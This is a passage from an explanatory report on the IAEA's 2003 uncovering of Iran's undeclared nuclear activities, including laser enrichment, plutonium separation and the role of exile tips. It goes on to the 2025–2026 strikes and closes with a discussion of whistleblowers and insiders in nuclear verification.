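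A spokeswoman for the agency told RFE/RL that it had wanted the samples because of accusations that enrichment equipment had been tested at Kalaye Electric with nuclear material that Iran should have declared. The exiles had made part of this accusation in February. News reports placed their centrifuge testing site at Ab-Ali, well outside Tehran, but the posted text of the National Council of Resistance of Iran gives an address "in Tehran", 2.5 kilometres along the Ab-Ali highway, so the exiles may have had the location right. They did not mention the use of uranium in tests there, which is what made the testing a breach.

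In October 2003 Iran admitted to the tests at Kalaye Electric. The equipment there could separate uranium on a pilot scale, so Iran should have declared the workshop as a nuclear facility.

### Why the agency had to look abroad

The admission did not explain the HEU, because tests that stopped at 1.2% could not have produced particles enriched to 20% or more. Iran's explanation, first given in August, was that the particles had come into the country on second-hand or otherwise contaminated centrifuge parts. This meant admitting that it had bought parts abroad, after months of claiming that its programme was homegrown.

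On 1 November Iranian officials argued that the contamination could not have come from work in Iran, because Iran had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. This was circular, since the agency was still trying to verify the 1.2% limit. Iran could also have had a hidden enrichment plant, or have bought highly enriched uranium and handled it near the machines. Mark Gwozdecky, the agency's spokesman, said in PBS NewsHour's *Iran Open to Inspections After IAEA Reportedly Finds Enriched Uranium* (2003) that there were "a number of scenarios" and that the agency had to examine every one.

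More samples from Iran could help test its account but could not settle whether it was true. If the highly enriched uranium had arrived on imported parts, as Iran said, those parts should carry traces of it, and parts made in Iran should be clean unless they had touched imported ones. In October the agency therefore sampled all the major components of both kinds, along with manufacturing equipment, using Iran's list of which were which. But Iran could have contaminated an imported part itself. To rule that out, the agency had to know what kinds of uranium the original owner had handled, which required help from the countries the parts had come from. The board had already asked all other governments in September to cooperate.

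An earlier case shows why such comparisons call for caution. Inspectors found depleted uranium in samples from the Tehran Research Reactor's hot cells, shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment removes some of the uranium-235, and Iran had none in its declared stock. Iran suggested that it had come from shielded containers received from other countries. The agency compared the particles with samples taken in those countries and reported in August that the containers could have been the source.

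Two months later Iran admitted that it had secretly irradiated depleted uranium in the same reactor and separated a little plutonium from some of it. The agency's November report does not link this work to the earlier particles, and some of the particles may still have come from the containers. But the results of the comparison were as consistent with the secret work as with the innocent explanation.

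The HEU question took about two more years. Pakistan provided centrifuge components for analysis, and in 2005 the agency concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's claim that most of the HEU particles had come from abroad. The evidence for this explanation was much stronger than the evidence for Iran's explanation about leaking valves.

### The wrong kind of uranium in the waste

Between February and July 2003 Iran repeatedly denied having practised the main steps of uranium conversion. It was building a plant at Isfahan to make 200 tonnes of UF6 a year, and claimed to have designed the hardest parts from a foreign supplier's drawings and test reports. The agency's experts found this odd because Iran had thoroughly tested the easier steps. Engineers normally prove a process in the laboratory and then in a pilot plant before building the full-sized version.

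The inspectors were meanwhile checking what had happened to the 1991 uranium. In July a laboratory analysed samples from the experiments Iran had admitted to and found depleted UF4 mixed with natural UF4. China had supplied only natural UF4, so the depleted UF4 must have come from somewhere else, and Iran had not reported making or importing any.

On 19 August Iran acknowledged that its chemists had made UF4 in a Tehran laboratory from depleted uranium dioxide imported in 1977. Iran had later hidden this uranium by reporting it as a "process loss", the entry states use for material that sticks to equipment or goes out with the waste during chemical processing.

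The losses Iran declared were large, though small experiments can be wasteful. According to the IAEA's November report, in 1998 Iran wrote off 13.1 of the 50 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide it had imported and 45 of the 85 kilograms of natural uranium concentrate it had processed. Some of the material declared lost was used in the UF4 experiments, and nearly seven kilograms were used in the work that led to plutonium. Through its accounting, the agency had detected 1.9 kilograms missing from a cylinder, but it had not uncovered much larger amounts that Iran had written off on paper five years earlier.

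In its August letter, Iran admitted only to small laboratory experiments in the early 1990s. On 9 October, it acknowledged that between 1981 and 1993 it had produced kilogram quantities of practically all the materials important to uranium conversion, including UF6. The agency's sample had contained only one of these materials.

### A reactor without hot cells

Iran also soon changed its account of the Arak project. In February, officials said they had considered heavy water in the 1980s because they did not know whether enrichment would succeed. Now that it had, they said, Iran no longer needed heavy water and might not finish the plant. Within three months, Iran announced a heavy water reactor at the site.

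Iran said it intended to make medical isotopes at its planned Arak reactor, which would require hot cells to extract them from the irradiated material. But the drawings that inspectors received in July did not show any hot cells. The agency had meanwhile seen open-source reports that Iran was trying to buy heavy remote-controlled arms and leaded windows, which are standard equipment for hot cells. It pointed out that anyone ordering such items to those specifications should already have a design. In October, Iran said it had always planned two hot cells but could not draw them in detail until it knew what equipment it could get. It later confirmed tentative plans for another building with more hot cells.

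Hot cells are needed to make isotopes but can also be used to separate plutonium from spent fuel, so leaving them off the drawings made the reactor look both less useful and less dangerous. In November, the agency had not yet decided whether Iran's explanation fitted the equipment Iran had tried to buy. The agency did not name the reports that had alerted it to the attempted purchases, and nothing connects those reports with the exiles.

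### Lashkar Ab'ad

The exiles almost certainly supplied the lead to Lashkar Ab'ad. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Newly-Detected Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2003), dated 27 May, names Lashkar Ab'ad and the nearby village of Ramandeh, both close to Hashtgerd, west of Tehran. The agency asked Iran about both places that month, citing "open source reports". It did not mention the exiles, but the places and dates match closely.

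The exiles said Lashkar Ab'ad was a backup for Natanz, with several centrifuges set up for testing in a hall measuring 50 by 30 metres. They said a front company called Noor-Afza-Gostar ran both sites, and they gave its registration number and the names of its directors. They did not mention lasers.

When the inspectors gained access on 12 August, they found a laser laboratory whose staff were making and testing copper vapour lasers. Iran said the laboratory had originally worked on fusion and on spectroscopy, the study of how matter absorbs light. The inspectors saw no enrichment under way. They asked Iran to confirm that it had never carried out any enrichment, at the laboratory or elsewhere, and asked to take samples.

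The lasers were suspicious because copper vapour lasers can power the finely tuned lasers needed for the enrichment method that Iran had tried. In that method, operators heat uranium metal until it evaporates, then shine light on the vapour at wavelengths that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not. Each uranium-235 atom loses an electron and becomes charged, so a charged plate can draw it out. The vapour has to be in a vacuum, and a large imported vacuum vessel was missing from the laboratory. Iran said it had moved the vessel.

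The inspectors found the vessel on 6 October in a warehouse of the atomic energy organisation's agricultural and medical centre at Karaj. It was about five metres long and one metre across. Iranian officials said they had never used it and had packed it to return to the manufacturer. The inspectors took their samples at Lashkar Ab'ad the same day. Within a month Iran admitted that the site had been a pilot plant for laser enrichment and that it had used the vessel there in experiments on 22 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal. NTI's *Lashkar Ab'ad* adds that Iran reportedly hoped to produce five kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 7% in the first year.

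Iran confessed before the sample results came back. Iranian officials may have expected the laboratories to find uranium, as they had in samples from Kalaye Electric. But Iran was also under growing pressure from other sources, including the board's demand that it remedy its failures by the end of October.

The exiles were right that the atomic energy organisation was secretly enriching uranium at Lashkar Ab'ad, but wrong about how. Their knowledge of Natanz had the same gap. The inspectors found mainly agricultural research at Ramandeh, and Iran said it had nothing to do with nuclear fuel. But Ramandeh belonged to the Karaj centre whose warehouse later turned out to contain the laser equipment, and the exiles had said that the nuclear site at Ramandeh was inside a warehouse. The agency did not report that it was the same warehouse, and the centre may have had several, so this could easily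 be a coincidence.

The agency might have discovered the laser programme without the exiles. It had asked Iran about lasers in February, had visited some laser sites by June, and was puzzled by the uranium metal. The exiles gave it the location of a site that Iran had not volunteered.

### Kolahdouz

The next tip did not lead to a discovery. VOA's *Iranian Opposition Claims Tehran is Developing Nuclear Weapons* (2003) reports that Jafarzadeh said at a press conference in Washington on 8 July that Iran had built a secret enrichment plant at Kolahdouz, a military complex about 14 kilometres west of Tehran. He described it as the pilot plant where Iran would perfect the technology for Natanz. Reuters' *PRESS CONFERENCE IN WASHINGTON BY THE NATIONAL COUNCIL OF RESISTANCE OF IRAN* (2003) notes that he declined to identify his sources or provide substantive evidence.

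His description was odd because Natanz already had a pilot plant and inspectors had been visiting it since February. The agency still followed up the claim, and on 5 October Iran let a team into three locations that the agency had matched to the reports. The inspectors saw no work they could link to enrichment. They also took samples, but the results had not come back by the November report.

The 2003 evidence suggests that the exiles were wrong about Kolahdouz. The agency reported no evidence for their claim, and Iran's October admissions did not include the site, although they covered much more serious matters. The building was empty three months after the press conference, but it could have been in use earlier. The team may also have gone to the wrong place, since Jafarzadeh had spoken of one section near a river bank, hidden among warehouses.

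At the same press conference, Jafarzadeh named a uranium-treatment plant under construction at Ardekan, in central Iran. The agency's November list of relevant sites does not include it. The omission is not evidence against his claim, because the full reporting rules apply only after uranium ore has gone through several stages of processing.

### Where each finding came from

The table separates the first lead to each finding from the evidence that confirmed it.

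| Finding | First lead | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz | Tip: the exiles, and probably US intelligence | February visit |
| Uranium imported in 1991 | Another state: China | Iran's admission in February |
| 1.9 kg of UF6 missing | Accounting: a cylinder was too light | Iran's admission in October that it had used the gas |
| Centrifuge design from abroad | The experts' examination of the machines | Iran's admission in August |
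| HEU particles at Natanz | Sampling | Laboratory results; later tests on Pakistani parts supported a foreign origin for most of them |
| Centrifuge tests with uranium at Kalaye Electric | Tip: the exiles, and possibly governments | Particles, the missing gas and Iran's admission in October |
| Unreported UF4 experiments | Sampling: depleted uranium in waste | Iran's admission in August |
| Hot cells planned for Arak | Open-source reports of attempted purchases | Iran's admission in October |
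| Laser enrichment at Lashkar Ab'ad | Tip: the exiles | Iran's admission in October |
| Plutonium separation | None reported | Iran's admission in October |

The exiles' tips were among the first leads to three of the ten findings, each time by giving the inspectors a place to look. The exiles had also correctly described the activity at Kalaye Electric as centrifuge testing, but Iran admitted that the tests had used uranium only after it faced the evidence from the cylinder, the experts and the laboratories. Most rows include an admission by Iran, usually made after the inspectors had found something it could not explain. The admissions are therefore better evidence of what Iran had done than of its willingness to cooperate. The plutonium work is the exception, because the agency's reports mention no suspicion of it before the October letter. Without that letter, the inspectors might have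 missed the work for years.

Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the agency, told the board in June that the events behind ElBaradei's first report were the result "largely of information that came to the Agency through open sources", according to the Acronym Institute. This fairly describes how ElBaradei came to visit Natanz, but the breaches in that report all concerned the 1991 uranium, which the agency had traced by asking China.

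## What Iran admitted, and what the 18 years do and do not show

For most of 2003 Iran admitted little more than the inspectors could already prove, but in the second half of October it admitted far more.

### Why Iran changed course in October

On 12 September the agency's board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures. It also asked ElBaradei for a report by November that would let the board draw "definitive conclusions". If the board then found Iran in violation, the case would go to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iran Provides Documentation of Nuclear Program* (2003). On 16 September the agency told Iran that its samples from Kalaye Electric contained enriched uranium.

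On 16 October, Rouhani told ElBaradei in Tehran that Iran had decided to disclose all its past and present nuclear activities within a week and was ready to conclude an Additional Protocol. On 21 October the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany came to Tehran, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the protocol. The ministers offered Iran the prospect of easier access to modern technology once it had resolved the concerns about its programme. Aghazadeh's letter of admission to ElBaradei is dated the same day.

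The war in Iraq added to the pressure. *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford, 2012) connects Iran's February 2003 promise to declare new plants early with the coming invasion of Iraq. By October American troops were in both Iraq and Afghanistan, on either side of Iran. But fear of an invasion does not explain the timing of the letter, because Iran went on denying the centrifuge tests for six months after Baghdad fell in April. The deadline, the laboratory results and the European deal explain it much better, since all three came within the six weeks before the letter.

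Iran may also have concluded that it had few secrets left to protect. Rouhani later told fellow officials that the agency knew about most of the unreported work. If he already believed this in October, he would have seen little point in risking sanctions to keep denying the work.

### What the letter contained

In the letter, Iran admitted to the centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric, a laser enrichment programme and the separation of plutonium.

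Iran said the laser programme had run from 1991 to 2000 and had used 30 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal. It had signed contracts for laser work with suppliers in four countries, the first in 1975, under the shah. Under a 1991 contract, it received equipment for enriching milligram amounts to 3% uranium-235, and its experiments slightly exceeded that level.

These dates do not match when Iran used the 30 kilograms of metal. According to the IAEA, Iran used eight kilograms in Tehran in 1999 and 2000 and the other 22 at Lashkar Ab'ad from October 2002, two years after the programme had supposedly ended. Iran admitted to the later experiments only when inspectors followed up on the letter, in which it had promised "a full picture" of its nuclear activities.

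The plutonium work took place between 1988 and 1992. Iranian scientists put about seven kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide into the Tehran Research Reactor, typically for two weeks at a time, and processed three kilograms of it to extract plutonium. Iran said the scientists wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry.

The amount of plutonium was far too small for a weapon. Three kilograms of uranium dioxide contain less than 2.7 kilograms of uranium. Even if all of that uranium had become plutonium, it would have been about a third of the eight kilograms the agency counts as enough for one bomb, and two weeks in a small reactor converts only a tiny fraction. But Iran gained practice in the chemistry that could later have separated plutonium from the spent fuel of the planned reactor at Arak.

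On 23 October Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said it was nearly impossible to trace the contaminated centrifuge parts because Iran had bought them through intermediaries. Less than three weeks later the agency reported that it had obtained information about their origin, and credited Iran with helping. Iran had also left its drawings for a more advanced centrifuge out of the letter, as the agency learned in early 2004.

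### Where the 18 years come from

In its report of 10 November, the agency wrote that Iran had acknowledged developing centrifuge enrichment for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. The report did not show how the agency reached these figures, but Iran had said in August that it decided to start the centrifuge programme in 1985, 18 years earlier. The 12 years are consistent with the laser contract of 1991.

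The 18 years therefore measure how long Iran had been working on centrifuges, not how long it had been enriching uranium or running an enrichment plant.

| Period | Centrifuge work, by Iran's account | Uranium used |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | Obtained drawings and about 2,000 parts from abroad; many machines crashed | None |
| 1997–1998 | Made parts and ran mechanical tests at Kalaye Electric; first test with xenon gas | None |
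| 1999–2002 | Tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye Electric | 1.9 kg of UF6, enriched to 1.2% at most |
| 2002 to June 2003 | Moved the research to Natanz and fitted out the pilot plant | None at Natanz |
| From 25 June 2003 | Tested single machines, then a ten-machine cascade, at the pilot plant | UF6, at a plant Iran had declared |

On this account, Iran had put less than two kilograms of uranium gas into centrifuges, during only about four of the 18 years before the pilot plant started up.

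Most of the table relies on Iran's own statements, and Iran had already given one false starting date, 1997. But Iran had no obvious reason to make the programme look older than it was, so if 1985 is wrong, the true date is probably earlier.

The 18 years do not match the period of Iran's reporting violations, though writers have often used the number that way. *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Spies 2007), a law article that is far from hostile to Iran, refers to "an eighteen-year history of reporting violations". The centrifuge programme used no uranium in its first years, so Iran did not have to report it then, and the unlawful centrifuge work lasted less than 18 years. Other unreported work is older. Iran's uranium conversion experiments began in 1981, 22 years before the October letter, and Iran had told the agency about only some of them in 1998.

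### What was a breach and what was not

The agency did not count the building of Natanz or Arak as a breach. The pilot plant at Natanz was a closer case, because under the 180-day rule Iran's design for it was due about two months before Iran declared the plant, but the agency did not list this delay among Iran's failures. It may have been lenient because the old rule set the deadline at only "normally" 180 days, and Iran had since accepted a stricter rule.

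The breaches concerned nuclear material and the places where Iran had used it. Iran had failed to report:

- the uranium it imported in 1991 and the use of some of it to test centrifuges;
- the uranium metal for its laser experiments, which it imported in 1993;
- the uranium compounds it made in its conversion experiments;
- the uranium it irradiated in the Tehran reactor and the plutonium it separated.

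Iran had also withheld design information about the test facility at Kalaye Electric, the laser laboratories in Tehran and at Lashkar Ab'ad, and several other facilities. The agency listed Iran's repeated concealment as a separate failure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes. These experiments could have been lawful if Iran had reported them and let inspectors check them. This made Iran's reason for hiding them important.

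### The effective kilogram

In a letter of 26 February 2003, Iran argued that it had not been required to report the uranium it imported in 1991 because the total was less than one "effective kilogram".

An effective kilogram is a unit that weights nuclear material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For natural uranium, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by 0.0001, so ten tonnes count as one.

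Iran had imported 1,005 kilograms of UF6, 402 of UF4 and 401.5 of uranium dioxide. Excluding the fluorine and oxygen, these contained about 680, 305 and 354 kilograms of uranium respectively, or roughly 1,340 in all. Multiplying that total by 0.0001 gives 0.13 effective kilograms, a little over an eighth of the threshold. The IAEA arrived at the same figure.

But the agency replied that Iran had confused the threshold for advance notice with a threshold for reporting at all. Under Article 34(c) of the safeguards agreement, uranium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment comes under the full set of rules when it enters the country, whatever the amount. One of those rules, in Article 63, requires a report on any change in the country's stock within 30 days of the end of the month. For imports above one effective kilogram, Article 95 also requires Iran to notify the agency in advance.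 Iran sent the missing report on 15 April 2003, about 12 years late.

Article 37 of the agreement, which the IAEA published, is another problem for Iran's reading. It lets Iran ask the agency to exempt up to ten tonnes of natural uranium from safeguards, which is exactly one effective kilogram. If smaller amounts were already free of reporting, Iran would have had little reason to request an exemption for them. Yet in 1978 it requested and received one for just 70 kilograms of depleted uranium compounds. The shah's government made that request, so the officials of 1991 might not have known about it. But Iranian scientists were still experimenting with the same uranium in 1991, which makes an honest misunderstanding less likely.

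Iran's reading would also have let a state import almost ten tonnes of natural uranium without telling anyone. The agency treats ten tonnes as roughly the raw material for one bomb. The 1991 shipment was far smaller. The agency accepted that the quantity was not large but called it "not insignificant" for research.

Even if Iran had been right about the import, the defence would not have covered its other breaches, including the plutonium, the undeclared laboratories and the false story about leaking valves.

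### Why Iran hid the work

Iran said it had hidden lawful work to protect it from sanctions. In the October letter, Aghazadeh asked the agency to consider Iran's fear that disclosure would lead to more "illegal sanctions". Salehi told reporters that 25 years of sanctions had forced Iran to act "very discreetly", but that its activities were legal.

The agency's report gives this explanation some support. A foreign company was going to build the conversion plant at Isfahan, but the contract fell through in 1997. A laser supplier failed to get export licences for some of the equipment Iran had ordered in 1998. Iran also said it had tried and failed several times to buy a research reactor abroad. A government that has trouble buying nuclear equipment abroad has a reason to hide its purchases, whether it wants to produce electricity or build a bomb.

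Sanctions explain the secret purchases better than the secret experiments, though. The scientists who separated plutonium used uranium Iran had owned since 1977 and a reactor it already had. Iran may have feared that reporting the work would frighten off suppliers of other equipment, but in that case it hid the work because of how it would look. Building Natanz was legal, but Salehi was wrong to say the same of the unreported experiments.

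The United States saw the secrecy as a sign that Iran wanted weapons. Spies quotes a 2005 speech in which the American diplomat Jackie Sanders listed signs of such intent: building fuel plants with no clear economic or peaceful justification, keeping facilities and purchases secret, breaking safeguards rules without cooperating to correct the violations, and deceiving inspectors. Spies objects that a state could do all of this without seeking a bomb. It might want the prestige of an advanced technology or fuel for naval reactors, and governments often pay for projects that make little economic sense.

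Spies has a point, because most of Sanders's list describes secrecy in different ways. A state that hides a nuclear programme for any reason will probably have secret facilities, break reporting rules and mislead inspectors, so these are not three independent signs of a weapons programme.

The lack of an economic case when the program began in 1985 is better evidence. Iran was then at war with Iraq and had no working power reactor that needed enriched fuel. By 2002 it was building one at Bushehr and planning many more, which gave Natanz a plausible civilian use. Still, a government can want the ability to make a bomb later without having decided to make one.

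### The dispute over "no evidence"

The agency wrote in its November report that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme, and it did not endorse the American view.

One objection is that this confuses evidence with proof. Secret enrichment and plutonium separation are what one would expect if Iran wanted a bomb, so they are evidence that it did, even though they are also consistent with other explanations. It would have been more accurate to say that the agency had found no proof, or no direct link to weapons work.

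The agency also had limited means of finding such a link. Its inspectors mainly track nuclear material, and much bomb design work requires none. Sanders pointed out that a state could build a complete mock-up of a bomb's non-nuclear parts while meeting its safeguards obligations on all its nuclear material.

In its defence, the agency had received Iran's new account only 18 days before it finished the report. It limited the statement to what it had seen so far and did not yet call the programme exclusively peaceful. A finding of weapons work would have gone beyond what it knew.

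In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some of this work had continued afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009, and none that nuclear material had been diverted to it.

American suspicions about the years before 2003 were therefore largely right. But the 2015 findings do not show that the experiments Iran admitted to in October 2003 were part of that effort.

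### From the board to the Security Council

On 26 November 2003 the IAEA's board passed a resolution that "strongly deplores" Iran's breaches but welcomes its new cooperation. The board did not refer Iran to the Security Council. It warned that it would meet immediately to consider all its options if any further serious failures were found.

Ford thinks the board had no right to wait. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, and by then the agency had documented plenty of it. He blames ElBaradei and some board members for protecting Iran from sanctions. Spies, by contrast, thinks Iran's breaches were real but did not meet the legal criteria for reporting them to the Security Council. The word "shall" supports Ford's view, but the statute sets no deadline, and in November 2003 the board wrote of "breaches" and avoided a formal finding of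 non-compliance.

The board made that finding in September 2005, weeks after Iran restarted uranium conversion. On 4 February 2006 the board asked ElBaradei to send its reports and resolutions on Iran to the Security Council, which he did in the IAEA's *Letter dated 4 February 2006 from the Director General* (2006).

The delay in sending the case to the UN Security Council had at least one benefit, because inspectors had wider access while the case stayed with the IAEA. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran withdrew the wider access in the same month that the IAEA board sent the case to the Security Council.

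Iran later went back on its promise to declare new plants early. In March 2007, Ford writes, it announced it had "suspended" the rule it had accepted in February 2003, because its parliament had never ratified the change. The agency replied that Iran could not change the arrangement alone. The suspension mattered in 2009, when Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, came to light. Iran said it had started building there in 2007, after the suspension, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again in 2006.

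### The sites in late 2026

Both sites the exiles named have since been attacked. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor at Arak in June 2025. The United States struck Natanz that month and again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026).

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Satellite images from July 2026 showed little movement at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026). But Iran is building quickly at Pickaxe Mountain, a nearby underground site that it has not let inspectors visit. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026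 than at any earlier time.

Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency therefore cannot check what is left at Natanz or Arak, or say what has happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, that stockpile included more than 440 kilograms enriched to 60%.

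At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that Iran's attackers, not Iran, had caused the disruption, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The attacks explain why inspections stopped, but they explain less well why inspectors are still shut out, because the four governments cited the agency's view that no technical obstacle remains. However, Iran still faces the threat of further strikes.

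The agency has also not yet seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

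## How far exile groups and insiders can be relied on to expose violations

Inspectors who are shut out of a country's nuclear sites, as they largely have been in Iran since June 2025, depend heavily on people with inside knowledge. Arms control experts disagree about how far to trust such people. Some want treaties to give citizens and insiders a formal role in verification. Others warn that exile groups have political aims and have misled governments before. Still others would accept information from anyone, but use it only to decide where to send inspectors.

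### Making citizens and insiders part of verification

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, made the best-known case for a formal role. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) discusses a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments generally accept verification that is 90–95% effective for other weapons. That would not be good enough in a world without nuclear weapons, because a state that had hidden even a few could blackmail everyone else. He did not expect instruments and inspections alone to be effective enough.

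Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting a violation to an international authority both a right and a duty of every citizen. Each country would write this into its own law, so that informing on the government would no longer be treason. The idea was more than 30 years old. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard had suggested that the accused government pay informants a million dollars, tax-free, and get the money back if the information turned out to be wrong.

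Rotblat thought nuclear projects were especially exposed to this kind of reporting because they need many specialists. He also wanted scientists' organisations to keep a register of their colleagues and to notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institute recruited more young engineers than its stated work required.

As evidence that people would cooperate, he cited a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of those interviewed said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84% of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69% of other people. But all six countries were democracies, and telling a pollster that you would report an attempt carries none of the risk of reporting one.

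Rotblat knew that most people expected citizens' reporting to fail under a ruler like Saddam Hussein. He replied that Iraq would either have to accept international monitoring offices on its soil, where citizens could report, or reveal its intentions by refusing to sign. He added that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. His argument is too hopeful, because the secret police could watch who entered the offices.

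Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge, argued in *The Importance of Whistleblowing in the IAEA Safeguards System* (2012) that the agency would need its own intelligence service to search more than 150 countries for hidden nuclear work, and that nobody would give it one. Employees who knew about a violation could provide some of the missing information, but he thought relying on them would be "nearly worthless" unless the law protected them. He wanted safeguards agreements to shield informants from dismissal and prosecution, spare those who confessed their own part from punishment, and guarantee informants asylum abroad.

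A model treaty that lawyers and scientists drafted in 1997 already contained much of this. It made reporting a duty that overrode secrecy laws and employment contracts, and it let the treaty's agency pay for important information. Deiseroth found that the IAEA, by contrast, had a telephone line and an email address for whistleblowers, but only for reports of fraud and similar misconduct in its own programmes. An engineer who knew of a hidden centrifuge workshop therefore had no channel designed for reporting it.

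Deiseroth also described an employee of Matrix Churchill, a British engineering company, who warned the foreign secretary in a letter that the firm was exporting munitions equipment to Iraq despite a UN embargo. Civil servants ignored the letter for years. Legal protection would not have helped, because no official was willing to act.

Supporters of whistleblowing disagree about whether to offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. Rotblat thought rewards might encourage false reports, and he would have disregarded anonymous ones. Baker (2026), who studied 30 whistleblower cases from 15 industries to design a programme for AI regulation, recommends both rewards and anonymous reporting. Rotblat's rule would force the people he most needed, such as engineers in dictatorships, to give their names or be ignored, although they have a much better reason than hoaxers to stay anonymous.

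In the 2010s American officials and researchers shifted the idea from informants to technology. Bansak (2012) imagined whole populations helping to monitor a nuclear test ban by downloading an earthquake-detecting app, and quoted Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, in support of such phone sensors. *Innovating Verification*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, recommends using social media analysis and commercial satellite images to supplement governments' own checks. *Verification Challenges and Opportunities*, by Hartigan and Newman, dates the NTI reports to July 2014 and describes a two-year project with more than 40 experts, three US government departments and the governments of Norway, Sweden and Britain.

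This approach is much safer for citizens, who don't have to know a secret or denounce anyone, but it loses the information that insiders are best placed to provide. Phones might register an underground explosion, but they would not have detected the centrifuges at Kalaye Electric. Satellite images helped with Natanz only after the exiles had given the Institute for Science and International Security a small area to search.

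### Exile groups with a cause

People who distrust exile groups usually cite the Iraqi National Congress (INC), the coalition of Saddam Hussein's opponents led by Ahmad Chalabi. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, made their case in a speech to the Senate just after the committee published two reports on Iraq (*Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, 2006). He said the committee had concluded that the INC tried to influence American policy by passing on false information through defectors, aiming to convince the United States that Iraq had banned weapons and links to terrorists. American intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that the group would use its access to promote the overthrow of Saddam.

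The NCRI had a similar motive. In an article for the Middle East Forum, Michael Rubin says that the MEK once introduced CBS's *60 Minutes* to a supposed defector named Ahmad Behbahani, who said that Iran had bombed the Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie. Rubin says the man was several inches too short to be the real Behbahani. He also says that he and his Pentagon colleagues intercepted forged documents from the group, though he gives no details and is openly hostile to it. The group's later nuclear claims have a mixed record. Kerr reported that samples from Kolahdouz showed no sign of nuclear material. In the Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition*, Maryam Rajavi predicted that Iran would build a bomb within two years of November 2007, but it did not.

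However, a claim can be true even if its source has a motive to mislead. A government's enemies are usually the people most willing to collect and publish its secrets, and the NCRI wanted Iran's government removed just as much when it was right about Natanz.

### Tips as leads only

In 2005, Kerr acknowledged that the NCRI had been right once but thought its record since then was poor. He concluded that this need not matter much as long as the IAEA could check the exiles' claims. On this view, inspectors use a tip to decide where to look, and hold nothing in it against a state until they have verified it. They can therefore take information even from a group on a terrorist list without having to trust it.

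The strict form of the rule, that a tip is never evidence, is difficult to follow because inspectors cannot visit every place somebody names. They have to judge which tips are more believable.

### Vanunu and the photographs from Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. Before he left in 1985, he secretly photographed the inside of the plant. The following year he gave the London *Sunday Times* about 60 pictures and a detailed description of underground workshops where Israel separated plutonium and made bomb parts.

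Forged Hitler diaries had fooled the newspaper three years earlier, so it checked Vanunu's account carefully. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned him at length, and the former American bomb designer Theodore Taylor studied the photographs. Both found it convincing. On 5 October 1986 the paper reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Later estimates have mostly been lower, at around 90. The paper's figure was the weakest part of the story because it was calculated from the plant's output, whereas Vanunu had seen and photographed the workshops himself.

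By the time the article appeared, a Mossad agent had lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel continued to restrict his travel and contact with foreigners after his release in 2004.

His case strongly supports Rotblat's belief that a single technician can reveal a large programme, and Deiseroth's view that such people need protection. It also weakens Rotblat's distinction between democracies and dictatorships, since an elected government punished him.

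Vanunu did not expose a treaty violation, because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had no obligation to report the plant, and the IAEA had no right to inspect it. The disclosure changed what the world knew about Israel's weapons but led to no inspection.

### What Hussein Kamel said and what people heard

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons industries before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. By then, UN inspectors had spent four years trying to establish what weapons Iraq had made and whether any were left.

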